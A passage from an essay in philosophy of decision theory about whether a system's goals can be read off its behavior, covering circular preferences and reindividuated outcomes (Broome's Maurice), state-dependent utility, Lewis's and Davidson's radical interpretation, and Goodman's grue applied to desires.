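The top row allows only two patterns, always taking an apple and never taking one, so the polite guest counts as inconsistent. The middle row allows her pattern but still forbids 28 others, such as taking an apple from a basket of two but refusing one from a basket of four, which good manners could not explain. The bottom row allows every pattern, so even a guest who decided by tossing a coin would count as consistent.

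Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For the guest, this is a rule of politeness, but it can also be a belief. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who passes over the steak for a safer dish, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs. He does not want frogs' legs, but he thinks a kitchen that offers them can probably cook a steak. The longer menu changes how good he expects the steak to be, whereas the guest knows what the apple is like whether or not it is the last one.

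### Maurice's cycle

The philosopher and economist John Broome gave an example of circular preferences in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay home when he could climb. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured.

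Write H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, and ≻ for "preferred to". Maurice's preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, which violates transitivity, although he has a sensible reason for each. To remove the cycle, split staying at home into two options: $H_R$, staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and $H_M$, staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Broome calls this reindividuating the outcomes. The preferences become

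$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M,$$

and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent them.

Splitting one option into two does not formally require a reason such as cowardice, so it works equally well for someone with no good reason to tell the two apart. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, who buys shares and cares only about the return. Herb picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he happens to hate the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If Fiat-next-to-Renault and Fiat-next-to-Volkswagen count as two options, his preferences are transitive, like Maurice's.

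The general recipe has four steps:

1. Take any list of options and any record that contains one choice from each pair.
2. Replace each option a by several: "a when the alternative is b", "a when the alternative is c", and so on through all its rivals.
3. Each new option now belongs to exactly one pair, because its description names its rival.
4. Assign 1 to the option chosen from each pair and 0 to the option rejected.

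In every pair the person chose the option with the higher number, and a ranking by numbers is always transitive. Three original options make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Transitivity rules out two of them, the cycles in either direction, when the options keep their plain descriptions, but it rules out none after step 2. The function in step 4 is a trivial utility function because it is built from the choices it is supposed to explain. If the person chooses differently from the same pair on another day, we can add the date to the description too. If we add everything that happened before the choice, each option becomes a whole history.

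Susan Hurley's *Natural Reasons* (1989) anticipates the argument, and James Dreier's *Rational Preference* (1996) tries to answer it. Broome used it against a view of reason that descends from David Hume. On that view, no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and cycles are the standard example. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If people may redescribe their options freely, no pattern of choices is irrational. Otherwise, something must determine which differences they may care about, and a Humean cannot accept that.

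### Which differences may count

Broome's own solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His variant, the requirement of rational indifference, allows descriptions as fine as anyone likes but requires a person to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in that way.

Herb counts as irrational under both versions. The return on Fiat shares doesn't change when Volkswagen is the alternative, so the first version treats the two Fiat options as one, and the cycle returns. The second version requires Herb to be indifferent between the two Fiat options, but he ranks one above Renault and Volkswagen and the other below them. The polite guest counts as rational, provided that the rudeness of taking the last apple is a reason to prefer leaving it.

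The answer is less clear for Maurice, and two readers of Broome report it differently. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the first version to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. On Filipović's reading, they differ if it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing the mountains, because that makes the outcome worse. To judge whether Maurice is consistent, an observer would then have to decide whether staying at home is cowardly, which can't be determined from a record of his choices.

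Filipović shows how hard such questions can get with a version of the story in which Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down a real mountain. If feeling silly is a reason to distinguish the outcomes, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred isn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. If it isn't a reason, Maurice may ask why he should obey a rule that makes him ignore something he minds. To find out whether the feeling changes the value of staying at home, we have to ask whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the two outcomes, which was the original question.

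Broome would accept the appeal to norms, because he wanted to show that a theory of rational preference needs them. But it is a problem for anyone who hoped to establish from behavior alone that a system has goals. Two observers with the same record of the guest's choices can disagree about whether the guest is consistent, if one thinks good manners are a reason to leave the last apple and the other doesn't.

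Dreier tries to do without such norms by relying on the distinctions the person herself makes. Maurice's redescribed preferences include $H_R \succ R$ and $R \succ M$, so by transitivity he must also prefer $H_R$ to M. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to staying at home is no longer Rome. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical. Maurice can still work out what he prefers by imagining a choice between home and the mountains in which staying at home would not be cowardly. If he would then rather stay at home, his preferences are transitive. If he would still go climbing, then $H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_R$, and the redescription has not removed the cycle. So transitivity still rules out some combinations of choices and imagined choices.

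Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but if she goes there when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Nothing suggests that she prefers $H_R$ to M, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, yet her choices make sense. The natural reply is that in Mauricette's case Rome needs splitting, into Rome-instead-of-home and Rome-instead-of-the-mountains. Mamou considers an amendment along these lines, in which the person's comparisons with all the alternatives can be tested. He complains that people would have to check a great many impossible choices before they could count as rational, and that passing would still not explain why they draw the distinctions they do.

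Filipović's objection goes deeper, because Herb may pass Dreier's test. He quite plausibly prefers Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, given how much he likes it there, and we can imagine similar preferences for any cycle. If so, the test separates people who care about the pairing from people who hadn't noticed their cycle. That distinction is real and doesn't depend on anyone's view of courage or manners. But which group Herb belongs to is a fact about his mind, and his purchases don't settle it. Asking him would help only if he reported a preference he has rather than making an excuse for what he did.

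In a 1991 essay, Philip Pettit argued that people want or avoid outcomes because of the properties those outcomes have. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, although going will disappoint his mother. The evening attracts him as a trip to the cinema but not as a disappointment to his mother. On this view, two outcomes differ for a person if they differ in a property she cares about. Pettit concluded that decision theory cannot stand on its own, because it takes outcomes as given and needs everyday psychology to determine when two of them are the same.

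Properties have an advantage over tags that name the alternatives, because the same property turns up in many situations. If the guest cares about not taking the last one, she should also leave the last pear and the last slice of cake, and if she takes them, that is evidence against the explanation. A tag such as "an apple from a basket of two" implies nothing about pears. But properties lose this advantage if any feature can be one that someone cares about, since "being next to Volkswagen" is a feature of Herb's Fiat shares. Banning features that only relate an option to its alternatives does not help much. In Filipović's example, Herb thinks that Italian car shares do badly against German ones because of the countries' history in the Second World War. Being Italian is an ordinary feature of Fiat, but it matters to Herb in only one comparison, so it splits Fiat shares into different options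 just as the banned features would.

Mamou does not think decision theory should solve this problem. In the statistician Leonard Savage's classic version of the theory, the description of a choice must include everything relevant, which Mamou takes to mean relevant to the agent. Once the description is complete in that sense, nobody can escape a charge of inconsistency by inventing a distinction afterwards. Mamou calls for a separate theory to determine which descriptions are complete, but no such theory exists yet. Filipović replies that the pairing with Volkswagen is relevant to Herb, so a complete description would include it and Herb would again be rational.

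### Money lost going around in a circle

Whether someone can be made to lose money does not settle how finely to describe their options. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader one euro to swap it for a trip to Rome, then another euro to give up the Rome trip and stay at home. The trader now offers him the mountaineering trip for one more euro. Refusing would be cowardly, so he pays. He has spent three euros to end up with the ticket he started with, even though at every step he followed preferences that are transitive when the options are finely described.

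Broome denies that this shows anything wrong with Maurice's preferences. Once the trader offers the mountains, Maurice no longer has the evening at home that he paid for, because staying at home has become cowardly. Broome compares the trader to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and then sells it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader uses no knowledge that Maurice lacks, and that if transitive preferences have any practical benefit, it should be to protect people from such trades. He also cites a review of more than a hundred studies of people who violate the axioms of rational choice. The review found no evidence that anyone had exploited these people in this way.

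Whether Maurice ends up where he began depends again on how options are described. He does if options are things one can hold and trade, such as tickets. Filipović proposes keeping to this coarse level and dropping the idea that every rational person's preferences must be transitive in every situation. A coarse option can still include its history. In Dreier's example, 100 dollars received as a gift and 100 stolen dollars are different things to have, whatever the alternatives were. At this coarse level, Maurice's preferences really are cyclical, but he can avoid trading in circles by accepting the first offer that is good enough.

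This proposal makes transitivity easy to check, because an observer does not have to know what Maurice thinks of cowards. But the result is then weaker evidence about goals. Maurice fails the check even though anyone can follow his reasons. A machine that always picks the alphabetically first option would pass without having any reasons for its choices.

### Preferences in the mind and preferences in behavior

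Philosophers mostly treat preferences as mental states. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that preferring one option to another means judging it better in light of everything you consider relevant. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see but treat as real because their best theories refer to them.

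One argument for this view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose the basket holds two apples but a napkin hides one of them, so the guest takes nothing. A record of the basket's contents shows her refusing an apple from a basket of two, although she accepted one from such a basket last week. Her taste in apples and her manners are the same, but this time she thought there was only one apple. Another argument, which Sen made in *Rational Fools*, is that preferences defined by behavior cannot explain that behavior.

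The behavioral reading, on which preferences only summarize patterns of choice, is still common in economics. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends it with an argument about how finely decision theory has to describe options. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. A decision theorist who lists the options as "coffee" and "tea" finds her choices inconsistent. Indifference doesn't explain them either, because on both days she would have looked for her chosen drink if the flatmate had mislaid it. So the descriptions of the options have to mention the meeting and, over a longer period, the quality of the coffee, how much milk is left and whether she is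 in a hurry.

Thoma argues that the two accounts refer to different attitudes. The flatmate mentions a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. The decision theorist's model contains a preference for tea-with-a-meeting-and-enough-milk over coffee-with-a-meeting-and-enough-milk, and people who reach for a cup without much thought probably don't have that preference in their heads. Even if they did, it would explain less than the liking and the wish that produced it. She therefore thinks it better to read the model as a compact description of what people choose, from which an observer may infer the simpler desires. Read this way, the theory also covers habitual choices and the choices of rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours.

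Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that some mental facts are unavoidable, but only in describing the options. The modeler has to describe them as the chooser sees them, so the guest who overlooks one apple and sees only the other is choosing between that other apple and nothing. Her preferences can still be defined by her choices. Thoma credits the philosopher Christopher Clarke with a similar argument.

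In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) recommends the mental reading for describing how people decide, but holds that the behavioral reading is indispensable for telling them how they ought to decide. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* outlines an argument against this second use. If preferences are just past choices, the advice to be consistent gives too little guidance to someone in a situation she has never faced. In *The specter of revealed preference theory*, Beck (2024) argues that the recent philosophical defenses of the behavioral view all fail.

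Thoma's concession reopens the problem of free redescription. If the options are whatever the chooser takes them to be, an observer can remove an inconsistency by ascribing a suitable belief. When a guest accepts an apple on Monday and refuses one on Tuesday, from baskets that look the same, the observer can always suppose that on Tuesday she overlooked all the apples but one and politely left it. Sometimes this is true, but the choices alone do not show when, and an observer who is free to suppose it whenever convenient can interpret every guest as polite.

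## The man with the umbrella: charity in ascribing beliefs and desires

A man looks at a gray sky and takes an umbrella on his way out. He probably expects rain and wants to stay dry. But he would do the same if he expected rain, wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract water. Each explanation pairs a desire with a belief that makes taking the umbrella sensible, so an observer who ascribes a different desire can still explain the action by ascribing a belief to match.

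Limiting utility functions to outcomes excludes no behavior unless the beliefs an observer can ascribe are also limited. The restriction to outcomes seemed to work in the example of the lamp and the button, where a machine that pressed whenever a random lamp was lit maximized no function of the final count except a constant one. But that result assumes that the machine knows how the counter works. If it instead believes that a press in the dark will jam the counter at zero, copying the lamp is the best way to get a high count. An observer can likewise fit any goal to any policy by supposing that the system expects to reach the goal if it follows the policy and to miss it otherwise.

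### Two descriptions of the same bets

Between the wars, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring beliefs by bets. If the man will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if it rains, he seems to think the chance of rain is 0.7. This inference assumes that a euro is worth as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one. If he takes a taxi whenever it rains, he may need money more on wet days, so he might pay 70 cents even if he thinks rain is unlikely.

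Assume that for small sums the value of money is proportional to the amount. Two descriptions of the man then fit his bets equally well:

| | Chance of rain | Value of a euro if it rains | Value of a euro if it stays dry | Weight on rain | Weight on dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second description | 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each weight is a probability times a value, and only the weights affect his choices. On the first description, a bet that wins him 10 euros if it rains and loses him 20 if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. On the second, its expected utility is 0.3 × (7/3 × 10) − 0.7 × (3/7 × 20) = 1. Every other bet also has the same expected utility on both descriptions.

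Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. Let $p$ be probabilities that fit someone's choices, and let $q$ be any other probabilities that give every state of the world some chance. Multiply the utility of each payoff in state $s$ by $p(s)/q(s)$. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x_s) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x_s),$$

because the $q$s cancel. The man's bets therefore show that he gives both rain and dry weather some chance, and nothing more about how likely he thinks either is.

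### What Savage assumed

Savage's 1954 theory avoids this only among descriptions in which a given consequence has the same utility in every state. If someone's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities represents them under that restriction, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The second row of the table doesn't meet the restriction because its utilities are state-dependent.

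The man places the same bets on either description, so either way he satisfies the two Savage axioms that seem to rule out such cases. Roughly, the first requires that a person who prefers one prize to another also prefers it when he will receive it only if it rains. The second requires that the size of the prize not affect which event he would rather bet on. Baccelli concludes that no choice data support the assumption that utility is state-independent.

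It can even be unclear what the assumption means. In an example that Baccelli takes from earlier work, the event that people bet on determines an exchange rate. If it happens, a franc buys one crown, and if it doesn't, a franc buys half a crown. Someone is indifferent between winning 10 francs if the event happens and winning 10 francs if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that francs have a constant value infers that the person gives the event a probability of 1/2. An observer who assumes that crowns have a constant value treats the same bets as 10 crowns if the event happens and 5 crowns if it doesn't, and infers a probability of 1/3. There is no more reason to assume a constant value for one currency than for the other.

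A defender of Savage could describe the consequences more finely, so that "10 euros when I need a taxi" and "10 euros when I don't" count as different things. The same move made Maurice's preferences transitive, but here it conflicts with Savage's theorem, which requires constant acts, meaning options that have the same consequence in every state. No option can deliver "10 euros when I need a taxi" on a day when the man doesn't need one. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that even a weakened version of the theorem, with only two constant acts, requires impossible options. Someone who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone would have to rank an act that has the same consequence whether or not it strikes.

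An observer can learn more from a person's choices if the person can influence the event. Suppose the bets are about whether the man's roof will leak, and he can have it repaired. The observer offers him bets with and without the repair and finds, on a single scale, weights of 0.7 for a leak and 0.3 for no leak without the repair, and 0.6 and 0.4 with it. Let a euro be worth $v$ to him if the roof leaks and $w$ if it doesn't, whether or not he has it repaired. Dividing each weight by the corresponding value gives the probability, and probabilities add up to 1, so $0.7/v + 0.3/w = 1$ and $0.6/v + 0.4/w = 1$. The only solution is $v = w = 1$, so only the first description fits. Baccelli argues, under further assumptions, that influence is not always necessary, and that the problem is less severe for people who do not maximize expected utility. The problem remains for someone who maximizes expected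 utility and is betting on the weather.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis looked for a solution in the standards people ordinarily use to understand each other. Each wrote a paper called *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson in 1973 and Lewis in 1974. A radical interpreter starts out knowing nothing about what the subject believes, wants or means.

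Davidson's problem was mainly about language. His interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, but not what they mean. Suppose a woman holds a certain sentence true whenever it rains. It may mean that it is raining, and she is right, or that the sun is shining, and she is wrong every time. An interpreter can assign either meaning by adjusting her beliefs, just as one could assign different desires to the man with the umbrella by adjusting his. Davidson drew attention to this parallel with decision theory in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he dealt with this interdependence by "holding one factor steady while the other is studied". He held belief steady through the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to assume that the speaker is largely consistent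 and largely right. Davidson thought it was impossible to interpret anyone without this assumption.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, began with more facts and asked a bigger question. His interpreter knows the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system, including every movement, every particle and the causal relations among them. Lewis wanted to know how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. The all-knowing interpreter merely dramatizes the question. Lewis proposed six constraints:

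- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, so that, of the things he might do at a given time, the one he does has the highest expected utility.
- Truthfulness: Karl's attitudes include those that make up a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
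- Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought Davidson's method relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behavior and life history before turning to the meanings of his sentences. Lewis's approach therefore allows a creature without language to have beliefs, unlike Davidson's, which starts from sentences held true.

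Lewis and Davidson also differ over what charity requires. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of a theory that finds the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", and thinks it crude to ascribe our own opinions to Karl wherever possible. In his improved version, some single method of learning from evidence must lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to Karl given his. Likewise, some single set of basic values must yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. If Karl's experience was misleading, we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made in his place.

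This settles the umbrella case. The man has seen many people stay dry under umbrellas, so he could not reasonably have come to believe that umbrellas draw water. If he had grown up among pranksters who hid sponges in umbrellas, charity would favor the stranger explanation. Charity can also help with the table of bets. If the man has just heard a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain, he is more reasonable under the first description.

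Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the interpreter can't use this help yet. To apply charity to the forecast, the interpreter must already know what the man took it to mean and how likely he thought rain was beforehand, and both are facts about his mind. They argue that the interpreter must rely on Rationalization, and so on decision theory, to get from physical facts to mental ones. Lewis and Davidson both used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which often leaves open even which of two things a person thinks more likely. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karla may think snow in Copenhagen plus a successful career more likely than snow in London plus a successful career. Even if the interpreter knows all her preferences and they satisfy Jeffrey's axioms, they fit the opposite ranking too.

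Lewis admitted that charity and the other constraints might conflict, and that different compromises would then give different interpretations. But he would not accept that two interpretations could both fit the constraints perfectly and still differ on Karl's beliefs or desires. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". This credo, as he called it, commits him to adding constraints until only one interpretation is left, and he later added one about how natural the contents of a thought are. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that a better decision theory will solve the problem. If the conditions on preference are weak enough for ordinary people to meet, they leave too many interpretations open, and stronger conditions either apply to nobody or require facts that the interpreter doesn't have.

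### A saucer of mud

Charity limits which desires we can ascribe, as well as which beliefs. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, answers that he just wants it. If he wanted it for a potted plant or because he liked the smell, we would understand him. Without such a reason, it is hard to see what his "wanting" amounts to. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), Anscombe holds that a person must see what he wants as good in some respect. He may be wrong that the thing has the feature he sees in it, but that feature must really be "one of the many forms of good".

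By this standard there is nothing wrong with wanting to get wet, which can be pleasant on a hot day. The odd explanation of the umbrella fails because of the belief it ascribes, whereas a trivial utility function fails because of the desire. Such a function describes a system that wants to do exactly what it does, though nothing makes doing it desirable, which is like wanting a saucer of mud for no reason. A child who presses a button for fun whenever a lamp lights up would pass Anscombe's test, but a photocell would not.

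Robert Williams develops Lewis's approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He argues that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes her most rational, both structurally and substantively. An agent is structurally rational when her attitudes fit together, for example when she takes the means to her ends. She is substantively rational when she responds to the reasons she has. Pautz (2021), in *Book Symposium*, illustrates the difference with Sally, a prehistoric woman without language who picks a ripe tomato. On one interpretation, she sees a tomato and wants to eat it. On another, she takes it for a chunk of mud and wants to eat mud. Both interpretations make her structurally rational, but only the first has her believing what her eyes give her reason to believe.

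### Mistakes and unfamiliar minds

Davidson's charity requires an interpreter to find people largely right, which seems to imply that nobody can be badly wrong. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if charity were built into having beliefs, doubts about whether the external world exists could not even arise, which McGinn finds absurd. Lewis's charity is less exposed to this objection because it asks for beliefs that are reasonable given the evidence, and those can be false. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, discusses a world in which Sally watches red balls turn upward and concludes that they always do, but a demon with a tennis racket is deflecting them. The best interpretation ascribes this false belief to her because it is a good explanation of what she has seen.

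Plain irrationality is harder to accommodate. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, responds with an analogy to a pocket calculator. In every calculator of a certain model, a particular hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. If one calculator is defective, the state may play a different role in it, yet we still say that the number is in the register. In the same way, Karl may count as believing he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if nothing he does fits the belief. So one man can be mad as long as most members of his kind are not. Lewis concedes that it may be unclear which kind to use. A one-of-a-kind machine could be compared only with its own possible variants.

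David Chalmers objects to the substantive standards. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, he points out that we can easily imagine an agent with no morals and, with a little more effort, one that fails to learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine one that cannot draw the simplest deductive conclusions or that acts against its own ends. He therefore doubts that having beliefs and desires requires morality or learning from experience. But if the man with the umbrella need not learn from experience, we can no longer rule out that he believes umbrellas draw water. Chalmers would determine the contents of thoughts by their links to perception and to one another. An interpreter might then be able to tell what the man wants, but only by examining what goes on inside him.

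Williams (2021), summarizing the book of the same title, admits that the theory is unfinished for truly alien minds. Interpreting an alien would require an account of how its mind works and of what is rational for it, and nobody has one. The theory therefore cannot yet identify an alien's beliefs, though it does not imply that aliens have none.

### Whose standards

Suppose a woman eats nothing until sunset. An observer who values religious discipline may think she is fasting out of devotion, while one who sees no point in it may think she wants to lose weight. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson generalize this worry, arguing that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence will interpret the same person, Karla, in three different ways.

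Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity relies on nothing better than our own opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair answer for an interpreter, who must use some standard. It is a weaker answer to Lewis's own question of how the facts about Karl determine what Karl wants, because the interpreter's opinions are not facts about Karl. Disagreement among interpreters matters more for what people want for its own sake than for the umbrella, since nearly everyone agrees about what umbrellas do.

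For Williams, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational, regardless of what the interpreter or anyone else considers rational. He takes facts about when beliefs and actions are justified as basic. If two observers disagree about the fasting woman because they disagree about what is worth wanting, at least one of them may be mistaken. But we can't tell which one from her behavior, just as we couldn't tell from the dinner guest's choices whether good manners are a reason to leave the last apple. Chalmers adds that a fully naturalistic theory would have to explain rationality in nonnormative terms, and he is not sure that anyone can.

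### Stones, thermostats and lookup tables

Lewis applied his constraints to Karl, whom he already took to be a person, but Charity and Rationalization do not by themselves rule out ascribing beliefs and desires to a stone. Suppose that a stone would like warmth and company, as we would, but believes that it can do nothing to get them. Staying put is then as good as anything else it could do, which satisfies Rationalization. Its desires match ours, and its beliefs ignore no evidence, because it has none. The most charitable interpretation of a stone is therefore that it is a helpless person, which is absurd. Lewis's postscripts suggest identifying attitudes with physical states that play the right causal role. This would exclude the stone, because nothing in it plays the role of a belief.

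On Williams's more detailed answer, charity applies only to a system that already has inner states, such as human perceptions, whose function is to be produced by certain conditions, and other states whose function is to cause certain movements. A stone has neither. A thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature, and Williams is willing to say that it represents the room's temperature. Beliefs and desires are further states that mediate between perception and action, and charity determines only their content. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, notes that Williams assumes something else has already determined which states are beliefs and which are desires. The critics are therefore right that charity presupposes an agent, and Williams relies on the system's functions and internal organization to identify one.

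The organization matters because of Blockhead, a robot named after the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead responds to every situation exactly as Sally does, but by looking up each response in a gigantic table. Williams holds that it has no beliefs, because it has no inner states corresponding to hers. At first he required every believer to have a separate inner state for each belief. Pautz objected that this would also exclude a creature with Sally's experiences and behavior whose brain was a network without such separable parts. Williams dropped the requirement and now holds that the possible interpretations must suit how the particular thinker is built, so as not to prejudge the case of octopuses, groups or future general AI.

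Functions, in turn, depend on history or on regularities in how a system works. If atoms came together by chance to form an exact copy of Sally in a world without other living things, the copy would have no such functions. Williams accepts that the copy's experience of a tomato would give it no reason to believe that anything red and round was there, even though it would be disposed to behave exactly as Sally does.

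## Green and grue emeralds: whether some goals are more natural

A person's behavior can leave open what her beliefs and desires are about, even when nobody doubts that she has them. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise a puzzle about prediction. In one version, an object is grue if it is green and first examined before January 1, 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so it is also grue. The observations that lead us to expect green emeralds in 2031 fit grue emeralds equally well, but an emerald first examined in 2031 will be grue only if it is blue.

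The puzzle carries over to goals. One collector wants green emeralds and another wants grue ones. Until 2030 the green stones on the market are also the grue ones, so both collectors have reason to buy the same stones. An observer can't tell from thirty years of purchases before then which collector she has been watching. The purchases also fit grue-like goals with a date of 2031, 2032 and so on.

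Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it more contrived than "green," because whether a definition needs a date depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone first examines before 2030 and to green things that no one examines before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": something is green if it is grue and someone first examines it before 2030, or if it is bleen and no one does.

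### Odd goals with odd beliefs to match

A grue collector with ordinary beliefs may reveal her goal early. She expects emeralds to stay green, so she knows that any found after 2029 will be useless to her. She should stock up before then, which the green collector has no reason to do. But if she expects emeralds to stay grue, she thinks the new ones will be blue, foresees no shortage and buys at her usual pace. Her unusual belief then hides her goal, as it did for the man who wanted to get wet and thought umbrellas attract water.

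This collector is coherent. Lewis's charity also requires her beliefs to be reasonable given her evidence, but every emerald in her evidence has been both green and grue. To call her unreasonable, the interpreter needs a standard by which people should expect more green emeralds rather than more grue ones, and finding that standard is Goodman's puzzle again.

Perhaps we could find out what this collector wants by asking what she would do in 2030 if someone showed her a newly mined green emerald. But in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis proves that other odd interpretations still fit even if we know everything a person would do after any evidence. In his simplified version, an interpretation has two parts: a function C, which gives the probability of each possible world, and a function V, which gives its desirability. The interpretation fits if, after any evidence, the person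 does what has the highest expected V according to C. Call two worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Swapping the C and V values of equivalent worlds produces another interpretation that fits equally well.

For example, a collector is deciding whether to buy a stone. She also cares about the color of emeralds buried so deep that nobody will ever see them.

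| World | Probability (green reading) | Value (green reading) | Probability (grue reading) | Value (grue reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys, unseen emeralds are green | 0.45 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| She buys, unseen emeralds are blue | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 10 |
| She declines, unseen emeralds are green | 0.45 | 8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| She declines, unseen emeralds are blue | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 8 |

On both readings, buying has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and declining has 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so she buys. She is fairly sure, and hopes, that the unseen emeralds are green on the green reading and blue on the grue reading. If "grue" now means green for stones that someone ever examines and blue for all others, then on the grue reading she thinks that all emeralds are grue and is glad of it. Waiting won't show which reading is right, because they differ only about things she will never see.

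### Eligibility

Lewis's solution is to rank properties by how natural they are. Things that share a more natural property are objectively more alike. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as electric charge. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he ranks the rest by the length of the chain of definitions that connects them to physics. Green is far down this ranking, and grue is further down because its definition contains those of green and blue plus a condition about dates. The more natural a property is, the more eligible it is as the content of a thought.

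One of Lewis's examples compares the common desire to live long with the desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday would take the same care crossing the road whichever desire she had. Lewis holds that we should ascribe the plain desire to her because its content is more eligible.

Poor fit with behavior can outweigh eligibility. Lewis borrows Saul Kripke's example of quaddition, an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. A pupil who has only done small sums has done nothing that conflicts with quadding. Lewis says she is adding by default, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". To intend to quadd, she would have to do something that fits badly with adding, such as resolving to take up quaddition to tease philosophers. Similarly, a collector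 may want grue emeralds if she has read Goodman and put a note in her calendar to switch to new blue stones in 2030.

Applied to the collector without such a note, the argument is:

1. What she wants is fairly definite. (Lewis says this of what our words mean, and he is surer of it than of any argument against it.)
2. If an interpretation on which she wants green emeralds fits her evidence and everything she would do, so does one on which she wants grue emeralds.
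3. Fit alone therefore doesn't determine what she wants.
4. Nobody can settle it by declaring what she wants, because the words and thoughts in the declaration have rival interpretations too.
5. No one has found another constraint that favors green over grue while treating all properties as equally good candidates.
6. So some properties are better candidates than others, whatever anyone thinks about them, and wanting something consists partly in having a desire for it ascribed by the interpretation that best combines fit and eligibility.
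7. Green is more natural than grue, and nothing she would do favors grue. She wants green emeralds.

Step 1 can be challenged. Donald Davidson, for example, accepted that what our words refer to is radically indeterminate. The move from step 5 to step 6 works only if there is no other constraint.

Even if the argument works, it excludes only some trivial goals. If a machine's responses to a lamp follow no pattern, a function that assigns 1 to the histories the machine produces and 0 to all others is much like grue, because only a long list can describe what those histories share. But a stone that never moves can have the goal of staying where it is, which is a far simpler property than being an emerald. Lewis still excludes the stone because nothing in it plays the role of a belief.

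### Putnam's reply

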